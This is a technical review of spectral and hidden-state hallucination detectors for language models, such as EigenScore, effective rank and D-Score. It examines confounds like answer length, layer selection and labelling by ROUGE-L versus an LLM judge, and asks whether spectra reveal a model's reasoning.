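
The token-probability baselines for at least one model are also unreliable. In the FAVA results, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B have identical AUROCs, to two decimal places of a percentage, for perplexity and two entropies of the token probabilities (53.22, 56.90 and 53.80). Their accuracies are also identical, and only the F1 scores differ. Two models with different weights and vocabularies would hardly agree this closely on three measures. The same rows appear in the earlier LLM-Check paper, so the most likely explanation is a copying error there. This doesn't affect the comparison with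 the hidden score.

The D-Score paper also tests whether the score works better when the model can recognise the error. It asks each model whether each text contains a hallucination, then drops the hallucinated texts that the model failed to flag. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725. The paper concludes that much of the remaining error comes from claims that the model doesn't recognise as false. But the subset had only 118 texts, which gives a standard error of about 0.05. The change was also much smaller for Vicuna-7B (0.639 to 0.655) and absent for Llama-2-7B (0.629 to 0.628). Dropping clean texts that the models wrongly flagged didn't help.

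### How much the choice of layer can add

Both papers report results from whichever layer worked best on the test data. Choosing the layer this way would make even a useless score look better than chance. With 167 texts of each kind, the AUROC of a useless score varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.032. The best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.57. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the true effect is smaller. If the 32 layers behave like five independent ones, the best would average 0.54.

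The hidden score's results of 0.57 to 0.58 on FAVA are not far above this range. The D-Score's results are clearly above it. Its tolerance $\tau$ is another tunable setting, but a broad range of layers and tolerances gave similar results for Llama-3-8B on FAVA. Sriramanan and colleagues likewise report that the hidden score is very stable across layers, while the attention score fluctuates more.

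A fair test uses a layer chosen on separate data. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* chooses it on a validation set, and *D-Score* recommends the same for practical use.

### Entropy from layer to layer

Skean and colleagues computed the entropy of the token matrix's spectrum, here called matrix entropy, at each layer. The results show which layers compress a text's representation and which spread it out.

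The drop in the middle layers, however, comes mainly from the first token's very large hidden state. If that token's vector has length 1,000 and 50 other tokens have vectors of length 10, all perpendicular to one another, the entropy of the whole matrix is 0.05. Without the first token it is 3.91, so the low value gives almost no information about the other 50 tokens. The D-Score has a similar weakness because it compares every direction with the largest one. In this example it is 1 unless $\tau$ is at least 100.

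The better reason to use middle layers is that they performed well on Skean and colleagues' embedding tasks. Wang and colleagues cite this result to support their choice of layer. However, a layer that is good for classifying or clustering texts may not be good for detecting errors, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments the middle layer was barely better than the last.

The best layer for one-pass scores also depends on the kind of question. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds. Layers near the end of the network worked best for multiplication, while layers near the middle worked best for historical dates and for counting how often a word appears.

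### Length as a rival explanation

All these scores depend on the number of tokens. To isolate this effect, suppose that only the number of tokens varies. Every token vector has length 1, every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.5, and each token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens.

| Tokens | Hidden score | Attention score | Matrix entropy | Entropy divided by its maximum | D-Score ($\tau=5$) |
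|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.45 | −1.51 | 1.68 | 0.73 | 10 |
| 20 | −0.54 | −2.12 | 2.09 | 0.70 | 20 |
| 100 | −0.65 | −3.64 | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1 |

The hidden score and attention score fall with length even though both are averages per token. Matrix entropy rises with length, but dividing it by its maximum overcorrects. The D-Score rises up to 24 tokens and then drops to 1, because the largest singular value keeps growing while the others stay the same. Real texts are less regular, so these numbers only illustrate that dividing by length doesn't remove the effect of length.

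Experiments by Yeats and colleagues seem to show the same effect. They took correct responses with a fixed form, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and altered them in several ways. The table gives the AUROC for telling altered responses from correct ones, with all three subjects combined and the best layer chosen for each entry.

| Alteration | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
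|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number (most severe errors) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| A word such as "probably" added | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Response to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Response repeated with inconsistent numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Yeats and colleagues conclude that different measures capture different types of hallucination, with matrix entropy sensitive to incoherence and the other two sensitive to irrelevance. But the repeated responses are also longer than the correct ones, and the truncated responses are shorter. Length alone would lower the hidden and attention scores for repeated responses and raise them for truncated ones, and it would have the opposite effect on matrix entropy. All six results are in the direction that length alone would produce. A better test of incoherence would compare repeated responses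 that contradict themselves with equally long ones that don't.

*D-Score* acknowledges that length can influence its score and suggests reporting results separately for texts of different lengths, but its main results do not control for length. If hallucinated texts in FAVA tend to be longer or shorter than clean ones, length could account for some of the AUROC.

### Topic and wording

Topic is a second possible cause of differences in the score. The hidden score of Yeats and colleagues detected wrong multiplications with an AUROC of 0.92, wrong dates with 0.69 and wrong counts with 0.53. Combining the three subjects gave an AUROC of only 0.57, because the score's typical level differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. The multiplication result is still good evidence that an error can change the spectrum, since the responses have a fixed form and the right and wrong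 versions are almost the same length.

To remove the effect of the subject, Yeats and colleagues change the number in the response by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5. They subtract the average score of these six versions from the original's score and divide by the standard deviation of the six scores. This raised the AUROC for small errors across all subjects to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score. But if the original answer is wrong by one of those amounts, one of the altered versions contains the right answer, so the method partly tests whether the right number scores better once it is supplied. Suitable alternatives are also much harder to list for an open-ended paragraph.

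Varied wording could have a similar effect. A correct response repeats the question from the prompt, while a response to a different question introduces new words. With all subjects combined, the hidden score detected these mismatched responses best at the first layer, where the model has done little more than look up each token. The new words are therefore a more likely explanation than the model detecting that the response is irrelevant.

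On FAVA, Sriramanan and colleagues found that the hidden score detected invented content best, with an AUROC of 0.81, and wrong relations between entities less well, with an AUROC of 0.59. Invented content may be easier to detect because the model represents it as false. It may also contain more new topics or unusual names, whereas getting a relation wrong can mean changing a single word.

Rare words are a particular concern because tokenisers often split them into several pieces. In one of Sriramanan and colleagues' examples, "Tyrannosaurus" becomes five tokens and "Allosaurus" three. Swapping one name for the other changes the number of columns as well as the vectors, regardless of which name is correct. Ruling out word frequency as an explanation would require comparing true and false statements whose words are equally common.

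The test with the most closely matched texts uses pairs from FAVA's training data, which GPT-3 created by inserting errors into otherwise similar passages. On 500 of these texts, the hidden score of Llama-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance, compared with 0.70 for the attention score and 0.77 for the entropy of the token probabilities. Matching the passages removes most differences in topic, wording and length, so the hidden score's better results elsewhere may depend on such differences. But the prompts also contain several reference documents, which could dilute the signal from a few changed words.

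### Classifiers trained on eigenvalues

Some detectors give many eigenvalues to a trained classifier instead of reducing them to one number. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) does this with the eigenvalues of attention maps and of their graph Laplacians. A Laplacian is a diagonal matrix of each token's total connection minus the attention map. It is also triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, each equal to a token's total connection minus its attention to itself. The attention a token gives always adds up to 1, so the Laplacian adds information only if "connection" means the attention a token receives from others.

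With Llama-3.1-8B sampled at temperature 0.1, the single-number attention score had an AUROC of at most 0.67 on each of six question sets. The better of two classifiers trained on Laplacian eigenvalues had an AUROC of at least 0.78 on each set.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares similar features on Llama-3.2-3B. Its own classifier, SinkProbe, is based on attention sinks, tokens that receive an unusually large share of attention.

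| Features | GSM8K | HaluEvalQA | NQ-Open | SQuADv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 0.743 | 0.737 | 0.661 | 0.637 |
| Log-determinants of attention maps | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.723 | 0.739 |
| Eigenvalues of attention maps | 0.802 | 0.817 | 0.732 | 0.738 |
| Eigenvalues of Laplacians | 0.825 | 0.837 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| SinkProbe | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.758 | 0.769 |

The attention score averages log-determinants over heads, while the classifier in the second row can weight each head separately, which accounts for most of the improvement. Using individual eigenvalues of the attention maps adds at most 0.009 to the AUROC and sometimes lowers it. Using the Laplacian instead helps slightly more, but SinkProbe does better than both. The useful information may therefore be which heads attend where, and calling the diagonal entries "eigenvalues" adds little to that explanation.

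*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) describes EigenTrack, a detector that tracks the spectrum of hidden states as the model generates text. At each step, it computes the spectrum's entropy, the gaps between eigenvalues and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, then estimates whether the model is hallucinating. The aim is to detect a failure before it appears in the text.

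The Marchenko–Pastur distribution describes the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix computed from pure noise. For 64 independent random vectors with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, it places the nonzero eigenvalues between about 49 and 81. An eigenvalue far above this range indicates structure in the data. Ettori interprets a spectrum closer to the noise distribution as a sign that the model is drifting away from structured information. But the hidden states of neighbouring tokens are not independent, and they share strong common directions even in nonsense text. The distance from this distribution can therefore be a useful input to a classifier, but it is not a valid test of whether the model is processing noise.

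A classifier trained on the eigenvalues can learn whether a high value is a good or a bad sign at each layer, which theory doesn't settle, and it can combine many weak signals. But it can't use information that the eigenvalues don't contain. Rotating all the hidden states together leaves the spectrum unchanged, so if false statements shifted every token's hidden state in one particular direction, the shift might not show up in the spectrum. A classifier trained on the hidden states themselves could detect it. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trains such classifiers at every layer and compares them with EigenScore and the entropy of attention.

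Classifiers trained directly on hidden states are not always better. On FAVA, those that Sriramanan and colleagues trained for Llama-2-7B had AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.57, compared with 0.72 for the attention score. The classifiers had only about 230 training texts and thousands of coordinates per vector, so a larger training set might change the result. The researchers also trained a classifier to combine their different scores, and it did no better than the attention score alone.

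A trained classifier can also exploit length, topic and wording more thoroughly than a fixed formula. If hallucinated answers in its training data are usually longer, it can learn to estimate length from the eigenvalues, which will raise its AUROC on similar test data. Training the same classifier on the number of tokens alone would show how much of its accuracy could be due to length.

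## How well spectral scores find wrong answers

Answer length can distort the labels as well as the scores. To compute an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Most tests include too many answers for people to check, so researchers label them with an automatic rule. Some rules count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and others use a second language model, the judge, to decide whether the answer agrees with the reference. These rules give different labels often enough that a score can look good under word overlap and mediocre under a judge.

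### How labelling errors change an AUROC

Random labelling errors pull every score towards chance. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers labelled wrong that are actually right, and $\beta$ the share labelled right that are actually wrong. If these errors have nothing to do with the score, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. The ranking of different scores stays the same, apart from sampling noise.

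Systematic errors are worse because they can reorder the scores, and grading by word overlap produces errors that depend on answer length. If an answer has $n$ words, the reference has $m$ words, and their longest common subsequence has $L$ words, the usual ROUGE-L score is $2L/(n+m)$. If the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813", a correct twelve-word sentence ending in 1813 scores only 2/13, or 0.15. When the reference is a single word, any answer of six or more words counts as wrong at the common threshold of 0.3, and any answer of four or more counts as wrong at 0.5. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it counts as right at the 0.3 threshold.

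A score that rises with answer length therefore gets credit for predicting the labelling rule's mistakes.

### Two hundred answers checked by people

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares both kinds of label with human judgments. Three annotators each checked 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting documents. They agreed well with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.) The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the threshold for ROUGE-L was 0.3. The published precision, recall and agreement figures correspond to these counts:

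| | 70 answers that people considered wrong | 130 answers that people considered right |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L labelled wrong | 67 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini labelled wrong | 67 | 24 |

ROUGE-L and the judge both caught nearly all the wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also rejected 100 of the 130 right ones, while the judge rejected 24. Kappa with the human labels was 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.72 for the judge. Part of the paper's text wrongly credits ROUGE-L with high precision.

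These error rates don't apply to answers in general, because the sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed. The totals for whole question sets better show how large the problem is. When Mistral-7B answered NQ-Open without examples in its prompt, the judge accepted 39.0% of its answers and ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8%. ROUGE-L must therefore have rejected at least 80% of the answers that the judge accepted. When the prompt included five example questions with short answers, the judge accepted 35.8% and ROUGE-L accepted 20.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B with the same examples, the two methods accepted nearly the same share, 29.2% and 28.1%.

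Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic measure would not easily fix the problem. When the prompt contained no examples, ROUGE-L separated the answers that the judge accepted from those it rejected better than BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval did, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. This suggests that much of the problem comes from applying one fixed threshold to both short and long answers.

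### The same scores under both kinds of label

The paper then computes each detector's AUROC twice on the same answers, with different labels each time. It uses about 3,600 to 4,150 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD (without its passages). Scores that need several answers use ten sampled at temperature 1.0. The labels apply to a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1.

The table shows the average AUROC over the three question sets, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with the judge's labels. The log-determinant is the single-answer score from LLM-Check.

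| Score | Llama, no examples | Mistral, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 | 0.742 → 0.773 | 0.750 → 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 | 0.761 → 0.746 | 0.760 → 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 | 0.707 → 0.678 | 0.830 → 0.697 |
| Log-determinant | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 | 0.659 → 0.648 | 0.679 → 0.641 |
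| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 | 0.783 → 0.784 | 0.777 → 0.635 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 | 0.692 → 0.671 | 0.865 → 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.780 → 0.680 | 0.864 → 0.645 | 0.731 → 0.721 | 0.821 → 0.713 |

Without examples, EigenScore did better than semantic entropy for both models under ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy was ahead under the judge, by 0.074 for Llama and 0.056 for Mistral. With five examples, semantic entropy's lead under the judge fell to 0.027 for Llama and 0.038 for Mistral. The examples make the answers shorter and more uniform, which leaves less room for errors that depend on length.

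The paper's percentages make the drops in AUROC look larger than they are because it divides by the lower score instead of the original one. Its headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity on NQ-Open with Mistral, but the fall from 0.852 to 0.584 is 31% of the original score. The paper reports EigenScore's largest drop, from 0.873 to 0.669, as 30.4%, but it is 23% of the original score.

The effective rank in this study also differs from the score of Wang and colleagues. According to the appendix, it is computed from the eigenvalues of $Z^\top Z$, where $Z$ contains hidden states from the final layer. These eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $Z$, so the formula gives the lower of the two counts called "effective rank". The appendix doesn't specify what the columns of $Z$ are, but it presents the score as an extension of LLM-Check's log-determinant, so they are probably the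 tokens of one answer. If so, the poor results are little evidence about an effective rank computed from ten sampled answers.

They are still a reason to treat the original results with caution, because Wang and colleagues also used ROUGE-L labels. Most of the answers they list are only a few words long, so the length problem may be milder there. But their effective rank beat EigenScore by only about 0.003 on average, and a modest change in the labels could reverse that.

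### What answer length alone can detect

With ROUGE-L labels and no examples in the prompt, the number of tokens in Mistral's answer had an AUROC of 0.908, higher than any of the detectors. That high score mostly reflects the labelling rule. Similarly, duplicating the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers raised a detector's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, although the facts stayed the same.

Answer length still helps somewhat to identify wrong answers when the judge supplies the labels, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent and that an early error leads to more errors. Harder questions may also require longer answers.

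Under the judge's labels, EigenScore was only slightly better at finding wrong answers than the average length of the ten samples when the prompt had no examples (0.686 versus 0.680 for Llama, 0.656 versus 0.645 for Mistral). With five examples, it was better than length for Llama but worse for Mistral. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

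EigenScore should correlate strongly with answer length, because exact repeats lower the score and long answers almost never repeat word for word. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, which weakens its correlation with length but doesn't remove it.

A score that correlates with length may also detect something else. Agnimo and colleagues tested this on responses based on supplied documents by checking whether scores still separated right from wrong among responses of similar length. For Llama-2-13B, the share of responses with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, length had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. The probability of the whole response kept an AUROC of 0.64 or more in every fifth for Mistral-7B, but its AUROC fell to around chance or below for both Llama models.

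### OpenHalDet: seventeen datasets and four models

OpenHalDet, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 17 datasets that extend well beyond trivia to summaries, maths, code, tool calls and multilingual reading comprehension. The four main models are Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o-mini labels each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the benchmark drops the abstentions.

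The next table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models. SAPLMA is a probe, a classifier trained on the hidden states of answers labelled right or wrong. It learns from 60% of each dataset, while the other four scores need no training.

| Task | EigenScore | Semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.643 | 0.703 | 0.780 |
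| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.551 | 0.577 | 0.564 | 0.689 | 0.745 |
| Summaries | 0.521 | 0.531 | 0.563 | 0.579 | 0.633 |
| Maths | 0.724 | 0.556 | 0.740 | 0.714 | 0.781 |
| Science theorems | 0.622 | 0.586 | 0.671 | 0.590 | 0.743 |
| Code | 0.665 | 0.615 | 0.641 | 0.609 | 0.666 |
| Tool calls | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.643 | 0.769 | 0.892 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.576 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.705 | 0.687 |

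EigenScore did better than semantic entropy in 18 of the 32 combinations of task and model, so neither has a clear advantage. It did worse than perplexity in 24, lexical similarity in 25 and the probe in 28. Lexical similarity usually did better even though it only measures word overlap between the same five sampled answers and needs no hidden states.

EigenScore did best on maths and code. On maths, semantic entropy was close to chance, perhaps because the entailment test is poor at matching long chains of reasoning that reach the same result. Semantic entropy's advantage on trivia in *The Illusion of Progress* may therefore depend on the answers being short and easy to compare.

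These results may understate how well the original EigenScore performs, because the benchmark uses a modified version. The probe also leads partly because it was trained on examples from the same dataset it is tested on, and a user with a new kind of question would not have such examples.

Using hidden states does not guarantee that a method will detect wrong answers well. Of two methods that use them, MIND had an overall AUROC of 0.755 on Llama-3.2-3B, while CCS had 0.567.

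The evaluation by Li and colleagues appears to reverse a score whenever this improves its AUROC. Of the more than 500 AUROCs they report by task, over a dozen lie between 0.50 and 0.51 and none lies below 0.50. If each score had a fixed direction, chance alone should push some weak ones below 0.50. *The Illusion of Progress* has no AUROC below 0.50 either. Its stated rationale for effective rank is that a low value signals hallucination, but its effective rank rises with answer length, and ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as wrong. Its high AUROCs for effective rank therefore almost certainly come from treating a high value as the warning sign. A user without labelled answers cannot check which direction gives the better AUROC.

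### Four kinds of hallucination

Agnimo and colleagues fix the direction of every score in advance, so their AUROCs can fall below 0.5. They compare 46 scores on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, using four tasks:

- RAGTruth: the response must be supported by a supplied document, and people have marked the unsupported passages.
- PreciseWikiQA: short questions based on Wikipedia.
- LongWiki: long answers, which a judge checks claim by claim.
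- NonExistentRefusal: questions about things that do not exist, where the right response is to reject the premise.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. The Laplacian count here uses an entailment model's estimates of whether sampled answers contradict each other.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
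| Laplacian count | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

EigenScore was no better than the number of tokens at finding wrong answers on any of the four tasks. The Laplacian count was among the best scores on LongWiki. On PreciseWikiQA with Mistral-7B, Kernel Language Entropy had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy and 0.68 for EigenScore. With Llama-2-7B, Kernel Language Entropy had 0.70 and semantic entropy 0.71. For short factual questions, spectral scores based on an entailment model thus did better than EigenScore, which is based on hidden states.

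The eigenvalues themselves seem to add little. DegMat, one of the 46 scores, uses the same table of similarities as the Laplacian count but averages how dissimilar the answers are instead of computing eigenvalues. For Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, the AUROCs of the two scores never differed by more than 0.03 with any of three similarity measures. On these tasks, how well a score performs depends mostly on how it compares two answers, and computing eigenvalues from the similarities hardly changes the ranking.

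On RAGTruth, several scores based on disagreement between samples did worse than chance. For Mistral-7B, EigenScore and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.32 and Kernel Language Entropy had 0.29, so the samples tended to agree more when the response contained a hallucination. RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data. If the task with the most hallucinations also produces the most similar samples, a score can separate the tasks instead of detecting errors. Reversing the scores would not be a reliable fix, since EigenScore was near chance for Llama-2-7B, at 0.48.

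The definition of an error also matters. On LongWiki, an answer counts as wrong if a combined measure of accuracy and quantity falls below 0.5. An answer with ten claims, all of them true, scores 0.48 and so counts as wrong, because full marks for quantity require 32 supported claims. There is no obvious reason why an uncertainty score would detect an answer that is merely too short.

The choice of judge had less effect. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced their Llama judge with a Qwen model, it flagged fewer hallucinations on LongWiki, but the comparison between scores hardly changed. This fits the idea that random or uniform labelling differences do less harm than errors tied to length.

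### Errors that a model repeats

A spectral score cannot detect a false answer that a model repeats in all ten samples, even with better labels. Semantic entropy is also zero in this case, so the limit comes from comparing samples rather than from using spectra.

The AUROC of semantic entropy puts an upper limit on how common such errors are. Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers for which all ten samples have the same meaning, and let $g$ be the same share for right answers. A wrong answer with an entropy of zero can at best tie with a right one, so

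$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - f\left(1-\frac g2\right)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA with five examples, the AUROC under the judge's labels was 0.849, so at most 30% of the wrong answers can be fully consistent. On SQuAD, the limit is 52% for the same model and 60% for Mistral-7B. If half of the right answers are fully consistent, these limits fall to 20%, 35% and 40%. The true shares could be much lower, because the calculation assumes that semantic entropy makes no other mistakes. But the limits are high enough that repeated errors could account for a large part of the wrong answers these scores miss.

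Some of these cases are refusals rather than false beliefs. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, and a model that says "I don't know" ten times also has a concentrated spectrum. With five examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 questions on NQ-Open and 924 on SQuAD, about 27% of the answers labelled wrong on each. OpenHalDet excludes refusals, and NonExistentRefusal counts them as correct. The same refusal can therefore lower a score's AUROC in the first study, have no effect in the second and raise it in the third.

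Chen and colleagues proposed feature clipping as a partial remedy for overconfident errors. They argue that extreme activations in the penultimate layer make next-token predictions overconfident. Their method limits each coordinate of the hidden state to a range based on its values for earlier tokens, and leaves the sampling procedure unchanged. A model that would have repeated one false answer may then give different answers.

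In an idealised case, if a model gives a false answer with probability 0.99, all ten samples agree 90% of the time. If clipping lowers the probability to 0.90, they agree only 35% of the time, and the spectrum will usually show some disagreement. But if clipping lowers the probability of a correct answer by the same amount, right and wrong answers remain equally hard to tell apart. Clipping therefore helps only if errors involve more extreme activations than correct answers do. That may not be true of a misconception learned from many training texts, which the model may represent just like a fact.

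Clipping raised AUROC by at most 1.8 percentage points in Chen and colleagues' experiments. That gain is calculated over all questions, so it doesn't measure how many repeated errors became detectable. It is small compared with EigenScore's losses when a judge replaces ROUGE-L and the prompt has no examples, which are 7.7 points for Llama and 16.1 for Mistral.

Detecting a consistent error requires information from outside the set of samples, such as a retrieved document or an answer from a model trained on different data. A trained probe can also detect such errors in principle, because it uses the content of a single hidden state rather than the spread between several. But its training data must include consistent errors, or it may learn to detect only errors where the model is uncertain.

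### Untested models and restricted access

The models in these comparisons are mostly small. *The Illusion of Progress* uses models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Agnimo and colleagues test models with up to 13 billion, and OpenHalDet's main results cover models with up to 14 billion, with selected experiments on Llama-3.3-70B. Nikitin and colleagues tested Kernel Language Entropy on Llama 2 70B, but that method doesn't use hidden states. A more capable model might give fewer wrong answers and repeat the remaining ones more consistently, which would make disagreement between answers less useful for finding them. It might also express uncertainty more readily. Results from small models don't show which effect is stronger.

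The tasks also don't cover an agent's work over many steps, where one early error can affect everything that follows. OpenHalDet checks whether a model calls a tool correctly, but a single call is much simpler. Ten samples of an agent's work could take harmless actions in different orders yet all make the same mistake. Comparing only their last hidden states would reveal little about where they went wrong.

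EigenScore, effective rank and probes also require the model's hidden states, which outsiders can compute only with the weights. Users of a closed model receive only text and sometimes token probabilities, so they have to compute any spectrum from a different model's hidden states.

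## What a spectrum shows about a model's internal reasoning

Needing access to a model's weights would be easier to accept if the spectrum of its hidden states explained an answer as well as flagging it as uncertain. Wang and colleagues say that effective rank provides "interpretable insights into the model's internal reasoning process", and one of their tables has a column headed "internally interpretable". Effective rank and EigenScore get a tick in this column, while semantic entropy, P(False) and length-normalised entropy get a cross. The two scores with ticks are the ones that use hidden states, so the column seems to record whether a score uses them rather than what a reader can learn from it.

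### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Calling a score interpretable can mean at least three things:

- The number has a readable unit, so that a score of 3 means three distinct answers.
- The number reflects the computation that produced the answer.
- The number shows what the model is unsure about, such as whether an official was born in Leeds or York.

A score can have some of these properties without the others. A body temperature of 39 °C has a clear unit and reflects something happening in the body, but it doesn't identify the infection.

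Effective rank comes closest to having an easily interpreted unit, although ten paraphrases of one answer can score nearly 6. EigenScore has no such unit because it is an average of logarithms. But even a clear unit would not make a score informative about the model's computation. For example, the number of different texts among ten answers is easy to interpret, but anyone can count them by hand without learning anything about the network.

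### The argument from hidden states to reasoning

The introduction to Wang and colleagues' paper suggests an argument with three steps:

1. Hidden states carry information about meaning and about how the model reasons.
2. When the model lacks knowledge, small random differences send its samples along different reasoning paths, and the hidden states spread out.
3. The spectrum measures this spread, so it describes the model's reasoning.

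Classifiers trained on hidden states provide good evidence for the first step. The second is more doubtful because of when the hidden states arise. Suppose a model answers with a single token, which is Leeds, York or Hull with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. That state is the same in all ten samples, because the model has not yet sampled a token. A matrix with ten copies of it as columns has an effective rank of 1, however uncertain the model is. At this point, the uncertainty is contained in that single vector, not in the spread between vectors.

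The columns that Wang and colleagues use are computed later. In their equations, the hidden state $h_t$ depends on the sampled token $y_t$, so the state at the end of an answer is computed after that answer has been chosen. For a one-token answer, the spectrum describes how the model represents "Leeds", "York" and "Hull" after the software has sampled each one and fed it back, not the computation that made Leeds more likely than York. In longer answers, the hidden states of early tokens influence the rest of the text, but the last token's state can only influence what follows it, usually a marker that ends the answer.

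The "different reasoning paths" in the second step are therefore different texts. Wang and colleagues' variance argument doesn't fill this gap, because it concerns how much hidden states vary, not what they represent.

### One answer reached by two routes

Suppose a model answers "378" in all ten samples when asked for 27 × 14. It may have memorised the product, or its layers may have added 270 and 108. The ten hidden states are identical in either case, so the effective rank is 1 and does not show which happened.

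Suppose the model writes out its working for 27 × 14. Five responses add 27 × 10 and 27 × 4, and the other five subtract 3 × 14 from 30 × 14. Because the texts differ, the last token's hidden state can differ too. If that state mainly represents the number 378, the effective rank stays near 1 and the spectrum doesn't show that the model used two methods. If it also represents the preceding steps, the effective rank rises towards 2, even though all ten answers agree. A detector would then treat the use of two sound methods as a sign of error. Responses that use the same method but reach two conflicting answers could also raise the effective rank to about 2.

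### Equal spectra with different subjects

Even if the hidden states did describe the reasoning, their singular values would lose the subject of it. Let $A$ be a representation matrix whose columns are sampled answers, and let $Q$ be a rotation, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Then

$$(QA)^\top (QA) = A^\top Q^\top Q A = A^\top A$$

Rotating a matrix of hidden representations does not change its Gram matrix, so its spectrum stays the same. A rotation can map the directions for Leeds, York and Hull onto the directions for three painters. Ten guesses about a birthplace can therefore have exactly the same eigenvalues as ten guesses about who painted a picture.

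Chen and colleagues give a real pair of this kind. LLaMA-7B consistently answered "electors" when asked which German princes chose the Holy Roman Emperor, and "the detroit red wings" when asked who has won the most Stanley Cups. The first answer is right, but the reference answer to the second question is the Montreal Canadiens. EigenScore was −2.63 for both. The text-based scores were no better. Lexical similarity was 1.0 for both questions, and the perplexities were 0.361 and 0.366.

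Semantic entropy, like any single number, loses content, but computing it first sorts the answers into groups that a reader can inspect. The eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1 don't show which six answers belong together, although the Gram matrix does. Gruber and colleagues note that the density matrix generally doesn't determine the distribution of the embeddings. For example, an even split between perpendicular unit vectors $a$ and $b$ gives the same density matrix as an even split between $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$.

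Scores computed from a single text have the same weakness, so *D-Score* describes its score as a risk signal and not a direct test of truth. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related example for Chain-of-Embedding, a score based on the size and angle of the changes between layers. It plots two pairs of responses, each with a right and a wrong response that have identical scores but follow clearly different paths through the layers.

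### The replacement test

Researchers could check whether a spectral score depends on anything inside the model by replacing the hidden states with a separate encoder's embeddings, while keeping the sampled answers, labels and formula the same. If the AUROC stays the same, the score reflects a property of the outputs that can also be measured without the hidden states.

A drop in AUROC would be harder to interpret, because the model's hidden states might reflect information the model has about the answers, or the model might just be a better text encoder than the replacement. It would help to add a third condition that uses the hidden states of a different language model of similar size, given the same answers. If those worked equally well, the advantage would have little to do with the original model's reasoning.

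Spectral scores still appear to lack a clean test of this kind, but several comparisons come close. Wang and colleagues compare effective rank with discrete semantic entropy, which uses only the text of the same ten answers. Effective rank had a higher average AUROC, by 0.005 for Llama-2-7B, 0.007 for Llama-2-13B and 0.002 for Mistral-7B. The two scores differ in formula as well as input, but gaps this small make a large contribution from the hidden states unlikely.

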